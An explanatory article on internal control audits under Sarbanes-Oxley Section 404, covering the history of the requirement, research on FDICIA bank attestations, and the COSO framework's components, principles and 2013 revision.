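# Sarbanes-Oxley internal control audits and the COSO framework

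## What is an internal control audit, and what does Section 404 require?

In an internal control audit, an independent accounting firm examines the procedures a company uses to keep its published accounts accurate. Larger public companies in the United States must have one every year. Congress introduced this requirement in Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. The firm that audits a company's accounts must also audit its controls, and it gives an opinion on each.

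Most controls are ordinary. One common rule bars the employee who sets up a payment to a supplier from also signing the check, so that a second person looks at each payment before money leaves. The Center for Audit Quality, a policy group affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, describes this rule in its introductory *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* as a way to reduce the risk of unauthorized payments.

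An auditor could examine a year of such payments in two ways. She could take a sample, compare each payment with the invoice and the bank statement, and conclude that the total in the accounts is right. Or she could take the same sample and ask who approved each payment, whether that person was someone other than the employee who set it up, and whether the approver knew enough to spot a bad invoice. The first exercise checks a figure and the second checks the process that produced it. The results can differ. If a clerk has signed off her own payments all year but happens to be honest and careful, the total will be correct and the control will still have failed, because nothing would have stopped a dishonest clerk. Auditors therefore may not reason from correct figures to good controls. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard now in force for these audits, they must test a control directly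 before they conclude that it works. (The PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets audit standards for US public companies and inspects their auditors.)

### The basic terms

The PCAOB and federal securities rules define internal control over financial reporting, or ICFR, as the processes meant to give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are reliable and follow generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. The chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise these processes, and the board, managers and other staff carry them out. ICFR includes keeping accurate records, authorizing receipts and spending, and preventing or promptly detecting any misuse of assets large enough to affect the accounts. It excludes the company's many other controls, such as those over factory safety. It also excludes the auditor's own work,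 so an error the auditor catches doesn't count as one the company's controls caught.

The two-person payment rule is a *preventive* control because it is meant to stop errors or fraud before they happen. It is based on the assumption, usually correct, that two employees are less likely to collude than one is to cheat, and less likely to make the same mistake. Passwords on the accounting software are also preventive. A *detective* control finds problems afterwards. The standard example is a bank reconciliation, in which an employee compares the cash balance in the company's books with the bank's records and investigates any difference. A manager's monthly comparison of spending with the budget is a similar but less precise control. Companies generally need both types, because a second signature can't prevent a withdrawal that bypasses the payments desk, and a reconciliation detects that withdrawal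 only after the money has gone.

No set of controls can guarantee correct accounts, because staff make mistakes, employees sometimes collude, senior managers can override rules, and companies limit what they spend on checks. The law requires only *reasonable assurance*, which the Center for Audit Quality explains as the level of assurance a careful official would want when running his or her own affairs. This level is not defined as a percentage. Some figures, such as expected losses on loans, have no single right value, so controls can only make the way managers reach their judgment more rigorous. The auditor also works to reasonable assurance, so a clean opinion does not guarantee that the controls are effective.

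A *control deficiency* exists when a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time, in the normal course of their work. The control may be missing or badly designed, as when a company has no second-signature rule or exempts the payments most open to abuse. Or it may be well designed but badly carried out, as when the second signer routinely approves blank checks. A *significant deficiency* is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting.

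The next level up is the *material weakness*, a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in its annual or quarterly accounts in time. "Material" means, roughly, big or important enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. The PCAOB's *A Layperson's Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* gives examples from the early years of the regime: accounting staff without the expertise to prepare accurate accounts, important balances that nobody reconciles, and an employee who earns commission on a sale, approves the related loan and also reconciles the bank account. Auditors apply formal tests of likelihood and size to decide which deficiencies reach this level. A single material weakness makes a company's ICFR ineffective, however good its other controls are.

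### What the Act requires

US public companies have had to maintain adequate accounting controls since the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added duties to report on those controls.

Section 404(a) directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, to write rules requiring management to include an internal control report in every annual report. In that report, management must accept responsibility for maintaining adequate controls over financial reporting and assess whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. The duty applies to companies of all sizes, though Section 405 exempts registered investment companies such as mutual funds. Management must do the assessment itself, and AS 2201 requires the auditor to obtain a written statement from management that it did not use the auditor's procedures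 as part of the basis for its assessment.

Section 404(b) requires the auditor to "attest to, and report on, the assessment made by the management." An *attestation* is a written conclusion by an independent auditor on a matter for which someone else is responsible. The auditor today gives an opinion directly on whether the controls are effective, and can therefore contradict management. If the auditor finds a material weakness that managers left out of their assessment, the audit report must point out the omission and describe the weakness. Section 404(b) could be read more narrowly, and some people argued that the auditor should only review how managers made their assessment. The PCAOB guide supports the broader reading, which prevailed, by citing Section 103 of the same Act, where Congress called for a report on the auditor's own testing of the controls, the findings from it, and any material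 weaknesses.

Section 404(b) now applies to companies that have reported to the SEC for at least a year and have a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) of at least $75 million. Companies with a float below $700 million and annual revenue below $100 million are exempt. Emerging growth companies, a status that can last for five years after a first public sale of shares, are also exempt. The SEC's proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would exempt many more companies.

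When a company is exempt, the Center for Audit Quality notes, the auditor of its accounts must still understand its ICFR, evaluate the design of the relevant controls and check that the company has put them in place. The auditor must also tell management and the board's audit committee in writing about any significant deficiency or material weakness found during the audit. But the auditor does not have to test whether the controls operate as designed or issue a public opinion on them.

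Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify personally, in every annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches them, and have recently evaluated them (within the previous 90 days, in Congress's text). Finally, they certify that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in those controls. Section 302 requires these certifications four times a year but involves no outside check, which Section 404(b) adds once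 a year.

### Who does what

Management builds, runs and assesses the controls. In many companies, the chief financial officer or chief accounting officer manages this work day to day. The board of directors' audit committee oversees it, and also hires and oversees the auditor. Before issuing a report on controls, the auditor must tell the committee in writing about every material weakness and significant deficiency found in the audit. The auditor reports lesser deficiencies to management and tells the committee only that it has done so.

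This arrangement is somewhat awkward because the auditor must also assess the audit committee that hired it. Under AS 2201, poor oversight by the committee is a sign of a material weakness, and an auditor who concludes that the oversight is ineffective must tell the full board in writing.

Congress created the PCAOB in the 2002 Act to register the firms that audit public companies, write the standards they follow, inspect their work and discipline them. The PCAOB does not audit companies itself. The SEC makes the reporting rules for companies, oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards. For example, the SEC gave final approval on November 2 to a PCAOB quality control standard that takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

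### One audit, two opinions

Under Section 404(b), the attestation "shall not be the subject of a separate engagement," so one firm audits both the controls and the accounts, in what auditors call an *integrated audit*. One test can then serve two purposes. If the auditor has good evidence that the payment rule worked, she can rely on it in her opinion on controls and can ordinarily also sample fewer payments when she checks the accounts. However strong the controls look, AS 2201 still requires some direct testing of every part of the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible.

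The firm may publish its two opinions in one report or in two reports with the same date. Each opinion can be clean ("unqualified") or adverse, so the two can combine in four ways. The opinion on controls has no middle grade, and one material weakness obliges the auditor to make it adverse. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

| Accounts | Controls | Meaning |
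|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The accounts are fair in all material respects, and the auditor found no material weakness at year-end. |
| Clean | Adverse | The published accounts are fair, but the company had at least one material weakness at year-end. |
| Adverse | Clean | The accounts are materially wrong, yet the auditor found no material weakness. |
| Adverse | Adverse | The accounts are materially wrong, and the company had at least one material weakness. |

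The third combination is nearly contradictory. It is possible because effective controls give only reasonable assurance, but a material error that the auditor finds and the company's controls would have missed is strong evidence of a material weakness. Adverse opinions on accounts are also very rare among public companies, because the SEC does not accept annual accounts that carry one and companies correct the errors first.

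The second combination puzzles people more and matters most in practice. For example, a manufacturer might record $30 million of January sales in December because nobody reviews which year a sale belongs to. In February the auditor finds the error by comparing shipping records with invoices, and the company corrects it before filing. The published accounts are accurate and receive a clean opinion, but without the audit the company would have published wrong ones. The PCAOB guide points out that neither the company nor the auditor has to disclose that the audit led to a correction, so the adverse opinion on controls may be the only public sign that the error was nearly published.

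A material weakness can exist without an error. The clerk who approves her own payments may have made no mistakes, but if she handles large enough sums, the reasonable possibility of a material misstatement makes the gap in controls a material weakness. An auditor who finds such a gap can still satisfy herself that the figures are right by testing them more heavily. Auditors had long done this before Section 404, when they were expected to "audit around" weak controls, in the PCAOB guide's phrase. Companies had little incentive to fix those controls because the public never heard about them.

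Knowing about a company's internal controls is useful to investors even when the annual accounts have a clean opinion, partly because companies publish quarterly reports without an audit. The auditor only reviews the quarterly accounts before the company files them, mainly by asking managers questions and comparing figures. A review is less likely than an audit to catch the $30 million error, so the accuracy of quarterly accounts depends much more on the company's own controls.

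The opinion on the accounts covers the results of the whole year, while the opinion on ICFR covers controls only as of the last day of the fiscal year. A company that ignored its payment rule until September and then enforced it can receive a clean opinion on controls, provided the rule has been working long enough for the auditor to test it. If the rule worked for eleven months but stopped working in December, and the failure amounts to a material weakness, the opinion is adverse.

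Auditors cannot do all their testing on one day. Under AS 2201 they gather evidence over a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the year. They usually test the controls over closing the books after year-end, because that is when staff perform them. The audit of the accounts has a stricter requirement, because a control can justify less testing of the figures only for the period in which it worked. The payment rule that started working in September may be good enough for the opinion on controls, but it cannot reduce the auditor's testing of payments made from January to August.

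## Why did Congress come to require audits of internal control?

Congress required audits of internal control in 2002, after twenty-five years of weaker measures. In 1977 it required companies to have accounting controls, but nobody had to report on them. The SEC then tried twice to make managers report publicly, and gave up both times. In 1991 Congress required a management report and an auditor's attestation, but only at larger banks. It extended that model to public companies in general after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

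### Bribes and false books

In the mid-1970s, inquiries that grew out of the Watergate scandal found that companies had made illegal political contributions at home and bribed officials abroad. More than 400 companies eventually admitted to questionable payments. Companies usually have to disguise bribes in their books, so the scandal was also about accounting. The SEC (1976) reported to the Senate that companies had falsely recorded millions of dollars to make such payments. Employees, and often top managers, knew about the false entries but frequently hid them from outside auditors, lawyers and directors.

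Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA). The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2016) divides it into three parts: a ban on bribing foreign officials, a duty to keep accurate books and records, and a duty to maintain a system of internal accounting controls. The two accounting duties apply to companies registered with the SEC, including those that do no business abroad. Williams, the SEC's chairman at the time, explained in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Harold M. Williams* (1980) that the controls had to give reasonable assurance that nobody used the company's assets without permission, that transactions followed management's instructions, and that the records were good enough to prepare accounts under the usual accounting rules. Congress reused much of this language in 2002 when it told auditors what to evaluate.

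The FCPA did not require managers to assess their controls or auditors to give an opinion on them. The SEC could take a company to court, but Williams expected the adequacy of a system to become a legal issue only after the system had failed. He therefore advised companies to document their controls in advance, so that they could later show that a breakdown was an isolated lapse. (Courts have since had to decide how far "internal accounting controls" extends beyond accounting.)

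### Two proposals for public reports

On April 30, 1979, the SEC proposed that managers include a statement on internal accounting control in their annual reports, and that an independent accountant examine the statement and report on it. The proposal thus already contained both halves of what became Section 404. Akers (1991) recounts two main objections in *SEC Proposed Rules on Report of Management Responsibilities*. Critics saw a public statement on controls as a statement about compliance with the FCPA, and suspected the SEC wanted it to find violations. They also objected to the cost of the accountant's work.

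In May 1980 the SEC's staff recommended withdrawing the proposed reporting rule, and Williams supported them. He denied that the SEC had meant to hunt for trivial bookkeeping errors, and said that if companies took responsibility for their controls without a rule, "so much the better." Some voluntary work was under way. In a 1979 memo, *Reports by Accountants on Internal Accounting Control*, the staff had told the commissioners that the accounting profession was about to publish its own draft standard for opinions on controls. The SEC withdrew its proposal and planned to revisit the question in three years.

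Several large financial failures followed. A 1989 speech by an SEC commissioner, *The Treadway Commission Report*, lists Baldwin-United and E.S.M. Government Securities among them. While Congress held hearings, five accounting organizations set up a private commission in 1985 under James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. The Treadway Commission's *Report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (1987) drew on 119 SEC actions against companies or people associated with them and 42 against auditors, all from 1981 to 1986. The commission could not estimate how common fraud was, because nobody could count the undetected cases, but it could say a good deal about how the known ones happened.

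In a large majority of cases the perpetrators were top managers, such as the chief executive or the chief financial officer. Many had not set out to commit fraud. In the commission's typical scenario, a chief executive under pressure to increase sales first has the shipping department work longer hours before the quarter ends, then delays recording returned goods, and finally books sales that no customer has authorized. Auditors had often missed or ignored warning signs, most commonly weak internal controls.

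The commission recommended that every public company publish a management report with an opinion on whether its internal controls were effective. Auditors would only describe the extent of their review of the controls, not give an opinion on them. This was a weak remedy because it relied on reports from top managers, who the commission had found usually committed the fraud. The commission's other recommendations, including independent audit committees at all public companies, partly addressed this weakness.

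The commission also saw that companies had no agreed standard for judging controls, and asked its five sponsors to develop common guidance. The SEC tried again in July 1988, with a proposal that required managers to assess their controls but required auditors only to read the report and note any material inconsistency with the accounts. Akers found general support in the comment letters for the idea of a management report. However, about 80% of those who commented on the assessment opposed making it compulsory, mainly because the SEC had offered no definite criteria. They expected either boilerplate or reports that misled investors, who wouldn't know what "effective" meant.

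About 40% of the 115 respondents said they already published some kind of management report on controls. This is evidence that the voluntary approach had some effect, although companies that write to the SEC about control reports are probably more likely than others to publish them. The SEC never adopted the 1988 proposal. The sponsors, known together as COSO, published their criteria in 1992 as *Internal Control–Integrated Framework*.

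### The bank attestations

Congress had already addressed internal control at banks. About 1,150 banks failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and Congress responded in part with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA). From 1993, managers of larger banks had to assess their controls over financial reporting each year, and the bank's independent auditor had to attest to the assessment. The reports went to the bank regulators, who could compare them with their own examiners' findings.

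Congress left it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, to decide how large a bank had to be, but did not let it set the threshold below $150 million in assets. The FDIC began at $500 million and has raised the threshold twice. The FDIC's *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, the rule behind the second increase, gives the coverage at each stage:

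| Date | Assets at which the control reports become compulsory | Institutions covered | Share of industry assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $500 million | About 1,000 of 14,000 | 75% |
| 2005, before the increase | $500 million | More than 1,150 of 8,900 | 90% |
| 2005, after the increase | $1 billion | About 600 | 86% |
| January 1, 2026 | $5 billion | Roughly 7% | 89% |

The latest increase released more than 700 banks from the control reports. The FDIC also raised the threshold for an ordinary audit of the accounts from $500 million to $1 billion, and both thresholds will now rise automatically with inflation. According to *Final Rule regarding Adjusting and Indexing Part 363* (Billingsley, 2025), the FDIC received more than 100 comment letters, mostly from community banks and generally in favor. Some opponents warned that banks without audits might send regulators unreliable figures.

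The FDIC argues that the industry has consolidated, so a $5 billion threshold still covers most of the industry's assets and about the same proportion of banks as in 1993. Adjusting for inflation alone would have put the threshold below $2 billion, because consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 2005 and 2025. Banks that are public companies must still comply with Section 404.

### Did the bank attestations work?

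*How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (Altamuro and Beatty, 2009) compared changes at banks above and below the $500 million threshold, using the seven years before and after the law. At the banks that had to comply, the loan-loss provision, which is the amount a bank charges against its profits for loans it expects to go bad, came to track actual losses more closely. Earnings also became a better guide to later earnings and cash flows. The improvements were larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when auditors are present anyway, which suggests that the banks' own controls had improved. But the banks also became less conservative, holding smaller reserves beyond the losses they could document, and people who value that cushion may not consider this better reporting.

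LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, questioned the interpretation. FDICIA changed much else about bank regulation, and regulators may have supervised large banks more strictly because those banks mattered more to the financial system. According to a summary from You's university, HKUST (2010), the two examined each group of banks separately and found that the better loan-loss provisions came from the banks that had to comply. Earnings became less persistent at the exempt banks and their persistence did not change at the others, so the loan-loss result is more convincing than the earnings result.

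Jin, Kanagaretnam and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking*, studied 1,138 banks and found that those subject to the control rules had taken less risk before the 2008 financial crisis and were less likely to fail. In a companion paper, *Unintended consequences of the increased asset threshold for FDICIA internal controls*, Jin, Kanagaretnam and Lobo (2013) followed banks that grew past $500 million soon after the FDIC raised the threshold to $1 billion, and so were exempt from the requirement. These banks failed more often than two sets of comparison banks. But they had also grown quickly, which is a well-known cause of bank failure, so the result depends heavily on how well the comparison banks matched them.

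*Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring* (Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues, 2020) uses confidential examination records to study how regulators responded to the same change. At banks that no longer needed a control audit, examiners spent about ten more days on targeted examinations, which often concern controls, and gave lower ratings. These banks reported more loans as doubtful, but the number of loans with late payments did not rise. Some of the apparent decline at exempt banks may therefore reflect stricter examiners. The extra examination time also shows that examiners had been relying on the control audits.

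*The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA* (Dahl and Jenson, 2016) is the largest study and among the more cautious. It used 45,633 annual observations of banks from 2005 to 2015. When a bank was subject to FDICIA's rules on control audits and audit committees, its published accounts better predicted whether regulators would later downgrade it. The effect varied over time and was harder to see at banks subject only to Sarbanes-Oxley.

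The evidence suggests that FDICIA improved the accounts of larger banks somewhat, at least for loan losses. It can't show how much the auditors contributed, because the management report and the attestation became mandatory for the same banks at the same time. None of these studies could have guided Congress in 2002, as the first appeared seven years later.

### Enron, WorldCom and the 2002 Act

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after it had cut its reported profits for earlier years by more than half a billion dollars. Many of its worst transactions were with partnerships that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and profited from. The board knew about this conflict of interest and had required the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer to review every deal, and a board committee to look at the deals once a year. In February 2002 a special committee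 of Enron's board, led by William Powers, reported that these controls were inadequate and that the people responsible had carried them out badly. On many of the approval forms, the space for the signature of Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was blank.

The failure at WorldCom was simpler. The company paid other telephone companies to use their lines, an ordinary running cost. On instructions from the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, accounting staff recorded billions of dollars of these payments as long-term assets so that they didn't reduce current profits. Some of the entries were for hundreds of millions of dollars and had no supporting documents. A basic control, under which someone independent checks the evidence for each large entry, should have stopped them. WorldCom's internal auditors eventually found the entries, which Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor of both WorldCom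 and Enron, had missed. As in most of the Treadway Commission's cases, senior managers were responsible, and they had the authority to get around controls that would have stopped a junior employee.

Section 404 came from the Senate's bill. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 17 to 4 on June 18, 2002, but its prospects in the full Congress were uncertain. A week later, WorldCom announced that it had misstated its accounts by about $3.8 billion. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 on July 15. Both houses approved the final text on July 25, with three votes against, all in the House, and President Bush signed it on July 30.

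Cunningham (2025), a critic of Section 404(b), testified to a House subcommittee in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that the law was "passed at speed" in a public panic. He said it displaced a decade of more measured reforms, such as the stock exchanges' requirement for independent, financially literate audit committees. The record supports him on the speed and on how broadly the law applied. Under FDICIA, the FDIC had exempted more than nine in ten banks from the control reports. But Section 404 as enacted had no size threshold, so the attestation requirement covered small public companies as well as large ones.

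Congress paid little attention to what the requirement would cost. The debate was mostly about the new board to oversee auditors, the consulting work that audit firms sold to their clients, and criminal penalties for executives. In its report on the bill, the Senate committee mentioned the cost of the attestation only to say that it did not intend the attestation to be a reason for higher audit fees.

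The PCAOB proposed its first standard for these audits in October 2003 and received 189 comment letters. It summarized them in *Background and Basis for Conclusions*, published with the final standard in 2004. Companies objected that the auditor would needlessly repeat management's work. Investors expected the auditor to test controls directly and considered the cost reasonable. The bank regulators, after a decade of FDICIA reports, called the proposal a significant improvement on the standard auditors had been using for banks. The PCAOB kept its approach and predicted that the auditor's work would account for the smaller part of companies' spending on Section 404.

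## Against what criteria is internal control judged?

Auditors judge a company's accounts against generally accepted accounting principles, and they need a similar standard to judge its controls. Without one, two auditors could examine the same payments desk, agree on every fact and reach opposite conclusions, because one expects a second signature on every check and the other only on checks above $10,000. A reader could not tell whether an adverse opinion reflected poor controls or a strict auditor.

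Companies had raised this problem in 1988, and it arose again when the SEC wrote its rules under Section 404. The SEC's draft took its definition of internal control from an existing auditing standard. Several commenters objected that this standard explained how auditors should consider controls when planning an audit of the accounts, but not how managers could decide whether controls were effective.

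In its final rules, the SEC (2003) therefore required managers to judge their controls against a suitable, recognized framework. The body that publishes the framework must have followed due process, which includes circulating it widely for public comment. To be suitable, a framework must:

- be free from bias;
- allow reasonably consistent measurement of a company's controls, both qualitative and quantitative;
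- be complete enough that it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion;
- be relevant to internal control over financial reporting.

The SEC took these tests from the general attestation standards, which accountants also apply to subjects other than internal control. Managers must name their framework in the annual report, and AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same one. Managers must also state whether the controls are effective, not just that they noticed nothing wrong.

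### COSO and its alternatives

The SEC accepted the COSO framework as suitable but did not make it compulsory, because other frameworks existed abroad and Americans might develop new ones. As foreign examples, it cited the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants' *Guidance on Assessing Control*, usually called CoCo after the institute's Criteria of Control Board, and the Turnbull Report from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England & Wales. A company must give the SEC a conclusion on whether its controls are effective, even if it uses a foreign framework that does not require one.

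Nearly every US company uses COSO. According to Audit Analytics' *Adopting the 2013 COSO Framework*, more than 99% of companies with an audited opinion on controls used the current edition in fiscal 2017. Two still used the 1992 edition, and six named no framework. Among companies where only management reports on the controls, 70% had moved to the current edition, and many of the rest still used the 1992 edition.

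COSO stands for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Its five sponsors are the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of CPAs, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Management Accountants and the Institute of Internal Auditors. COSO is not a regulator and cannot make anyone use its framework.

The 1992 edition defined internal control broadly, as a process that gives reasonable assurance about an organization's operations, financial reporting and compliance with the law. Section 404 covers only control over financial reporting, and whether a control falls under it can depend on how a company keeps its books. COSO gives the example of a fence around a warehouse. The fence normally protects only operations, because a physical count of the stock would reveal any theft before the company published its figures. But if the company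 prepares its quarterly accounts from computer records without a count, stolen goods would stay on the books, and the fence becomes a control over financial reporting.

COSO published an addendum on protecting assets in 1994. The General Accounting Office (Congress's audit agency) and others had worried that management reports based on the framework would not cover everything the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act required. The SEC later wrote the addendum's definition into its rules.

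### Five components and seventeen principles

The framework divides internal control into five components. The current edition, COSO's *Internal Control* (2013), groups 17 numbered principles under them. The table paraphrases the principles and gives one example control for each component, adapted from the companion volume of examples COSO (2013) published with the framework.

| Component | Principles | A control that supports it |
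|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. The organization shows a commitment to integrity and ethical values. 2. A board independent of management oversees internal control. 3. Management sets reporting lines, authority and responsibilities. 4. The organization attracts, develops and keeps competent people. 5. It holds individuals accountable for their control duties. | A written matrix lists who may approve each type of transaction, and up to what amount. |
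| Risk assessment | 6. The organization sets objectives clear enough to show what could threaten them. 7. It identifies and analyzes those risks. 8. It considers the potential for fraud. 9. It identifies changes that could significantly affect its controls. | After an acquisition, finance staff reassess the risks of error in the accounts. |
| Control activities | 10. The organization chooses controls that reduce risks to acceptable levels. 11. It sets general controls over its technology. 12. It puts controls into effect through policies and procedures. | Software reconciles balance sheet accounts with supporting records and flags differences. |
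| Information and communication | 13. The organization obtains and uses relevant, good-quality information. 14. It communicates what staff need to know to carry out controls. 15. It communicates with outsiders about matters that affect controls. | Finance staff interview operations managers every quarter about events that could affect the accounts. |
| Monitoring activities | 16. The organization evaluates whether the components are in place and working. 17. It reports deficiencies promptly to the people who can correct them. | Internal auditors follow up each problem they have reported until someone fixes it. |

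Failures in the other components can be just as damaging as failures in control activities, which are what most people think of as internal control. In the earlier example of the manufacturer that recorded $30 million of January sales in December, the obvious gap is that nobody compared the December sales with shipping records. But the sales managers' bonuses may have depended on the December total, which is a problem in the control environment. Perhaps nobody had identified early recording as a risk, or the warehouse sent its shipping records to the accountants two weeks late. Or the company may have had a rule requiring the comparison, but staff had stopped following it and no internal auditor had checked. If the company only adds a review of December sales, the review will still fail when the shipping records arrive late.

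### What makes a system effective

COSO requires that each of the five components and each relevant principle of an effective system be "present and functioning," and that the components operate together. A component or principle is *present* if it exists in the system's design and the organization has put it in place, and *functioning* if it continues to exist in day-to-day operations. Auditors draw a similar distinction between the design and the operation of a single control. The components *operate together* when, as a group, they reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level.

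Under the COSO framework, an organization cannot call its internal control system effective if it has a major deficiency in any component, in any relevant principle, or in how the components work together. Excellent reconciliations therefore do not make up for a board that exercises no oversight. For reports under Section 404, companies and auditors instead use the SEC's threshold, the material weakness.

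Managers choose their organization's controls, because COSO does not list controls that every organization must have. A small organization's system can be effective even if it is less formal and less structured than a large one's.

### From a principle to evidence

Principle 10, on choosing controls that reduce risks to acceptable levels, is too general to test directly. COSO therefore gives each principle several *points of focus*, characteristics that help users judge whether the principle is present and functioning. One point of focus under principle 10 is segregation of duties, the idea behind the two-person payment rule.

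A company might enforce that rule by setting up its accounting software so that the employee who enters a payment cannot approve it, which gives the auditor something specific to test. She would probably start by asking the payments manager how the rule works, but under AS 2201 she could not rely on inquiry alone. The SEC similarly warned managers that inquiry alone will not generally support their assessment. The auditor could read the software's settings and check the list of users and their permissions for anyone able to do both jobs. She could watch an employee try to approve a payment he had entered and see whether the software blocks it. She could also select payments made during the year and confirm that different people entered and approved each one.

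If the clerk could change her own permissions, the auditor would also need evidence of who administers the software and who reviews changes to its settings. Both fall under principle 11, on technology, so one payment rule can depend on several principles.

If a company has too few employees to divide the work, COSO tells it to choose an alternative control, such as a monthly review in which a manager outside the payments desk compares every payment with its invoice. The evidence of this review would be the reports the manager marked up, the questions she asked and the answers she received.

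### How much judgment is left

Principle 1, the commitment to integrity and ethical values, is much harder to test. COSO gives it four points of focus: leaders set the tone through their own behavior, and the organization sets standards of conduct, evaluates whether people follow them, and deals with violations promptly and consistently. COSO illustrates these with invented companies. One requires employees to take online training in its code of conduct. Another pays an outside firm to run an anonymous hotline, and reports of possible illegal acts go directly to the legal department and the board's audit committee.

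An auditor can check training records and follow each hotline report to see whether anyone investigated it. These checks provide good evidence that the company runs an ethics program, but weak evidence that the chief executive would refuse to record a false sale. COSO acknowledges that some organizations have published honorable standards while their managers behaved differently. Enron had a code of ethics, but its board made an exception to it for Andrew Fastow's partnerships.

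An example in COSO's assessment templates shows how management might assess this principle. A company has no formal training on its standards of conduct and no process for evaluating individuals against them, and it improvises when handling violations. Management decides that together these are a major deficiency, so under COSO's rule it cannot call its internal control system effective.

That conclusion seems reasonable, but the framework contains no scale that leads to it. Suppose a company with forty employees has the same gaps, but its chief executive works alongside everyone and recently dismissed a salesman for inventing an order. Its managers could argue that the principle is functioning, since COSO accepts less formal controls at small organizations and not every point of focus applies to every organization. The auditor would have to decide whether to agree. The lack of a scale is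 a serious limitation because top managers committed most of the frauds the Treadway Commission studied, and their integrity is the hardest thing for an auditor to measure.

### What the 2013 revision changed

COSO kept its core definition of internal control and the five components in 2013. The main change was to state the 17 principles explicitly, with 81 points of focus beneath them. COSO also gave more attention to technology, fraud and board oversight, and extended the reporting objective beyond financial accounts. In *Newly released COSO framework a fresh look at internal control* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013), COSO board member Douglas Prawitt said that the principles "really don't introduce new requirements" but draw out what the 1992 edition already expected. Companies had until December 15, 2014 to switch, after which COSO considered the old edition superseded.

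If Prawitt was right, the switch should have changed few verdicts, and the evidence mostly fits this. Udeh (2020), in *Observed effectiveness of the COSO 2013 framework*, studied companies subject to the auditor's attestation. Auditors reported slightly more material weaknesses at companies that switched on time than before the switch, but fewer than at companies that switched late. Audit Analytics looked at 250 companies that changed editions between 2016 and 2017. Of the 162 with ineffective controls in 2017, 148 had also had ineffective controls the year before, under the old criteria.

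Explicit principles may have led to the small increase that Udeh found by making gaps easier to spot, but pressure on auditors is another possible cause. PCAOB's *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, a speech given while companies were adopting the new edition, describes faults in control audits as the most frequent finding of the board's inspectors. Auditors who expected criticism may have looked harder for weaknesses, whatever framework their clients used.

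Other research is more favorable to the revision. *The Adoption and Consequences of COSO 2013* found that companies with control problems, especially in information technology, tended to adopt the new edition late, and that these late adopters were less likely to report technology weaknesses after switching. It also found some evidence that adoption helped companies correct weaknesses, but some of them would probably have done so under the old edition too.

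*Does Prompt Compliance with the COSO 2013 Framework Signal a Commitment* compared 3,564 companies that had switched to the 2013 framework by the first fiscal year after the deadline with 347 that had not. Those that had switched were generally larger and older, and were less likely to have disclosed a material weakness. They also reported more conservatively, broadly meaning they were quicker to record bad news than good news, and their share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings. Both results held among companies with no reported weaknesses. The study interprets prompt adoption as a signal that a company takes controls seriously, which is more convincing than the idea that the new edition itself made companies more careful.

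The 2013 edition is still current. In February 2026 COSO published guidance on applying it to generative AI, which some finance departments now use for tasks such as matching invoices to orders. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same 17 principles. It advises companies to treat the output of these systems as claims to verify, and to control changes to prompts as they would changes to other important system settings.

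### Is the framework too general?

The Institute of Management Accountants (IMA), one of COSO's sponsors, told the SEC in *A Global Perspective on Assessing Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006) that before Section 404, managers and auditors had no robust method for reaching repeatable conclusions about whether a company's controls were effective. It called yes-or-no verdicts subjective and proposed abolishing them. Managers and auditors would instead agree on whether the risk that remained after applying the controls was low enough. This would probably give investors less clarity without removing the subjectivity, since someone would still have to decide how much remaining risk is too much.

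The institute also overstated the SEC's position when it said the SEC had acknowledged that the 1992 framework alone was not complete enough for consistent verdicts. In its *Concept Release Concerning Management's Reports on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2006), the SEC noted only that COSO did not give detailed steps for an assessment, and it distinguished such steps from the criteria themselves. The SEC did not say that COSO had failed the completeness test, which is one of its tests of a suitable framework.

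The main argument for general criteria is that detailed ones would not fit every company. The SEC considered it impractical to prescribe a single method of assessment for all companies. Its advisory committee on smaller companies had noted that small companies have too few employees to separate every duty, that their top managers are involved in more of the work and can override controls more easily, and that their procedures change often. A company with two people in its finance department could not follow a rule that three people must handle every payment, though a large bank could do so easily.

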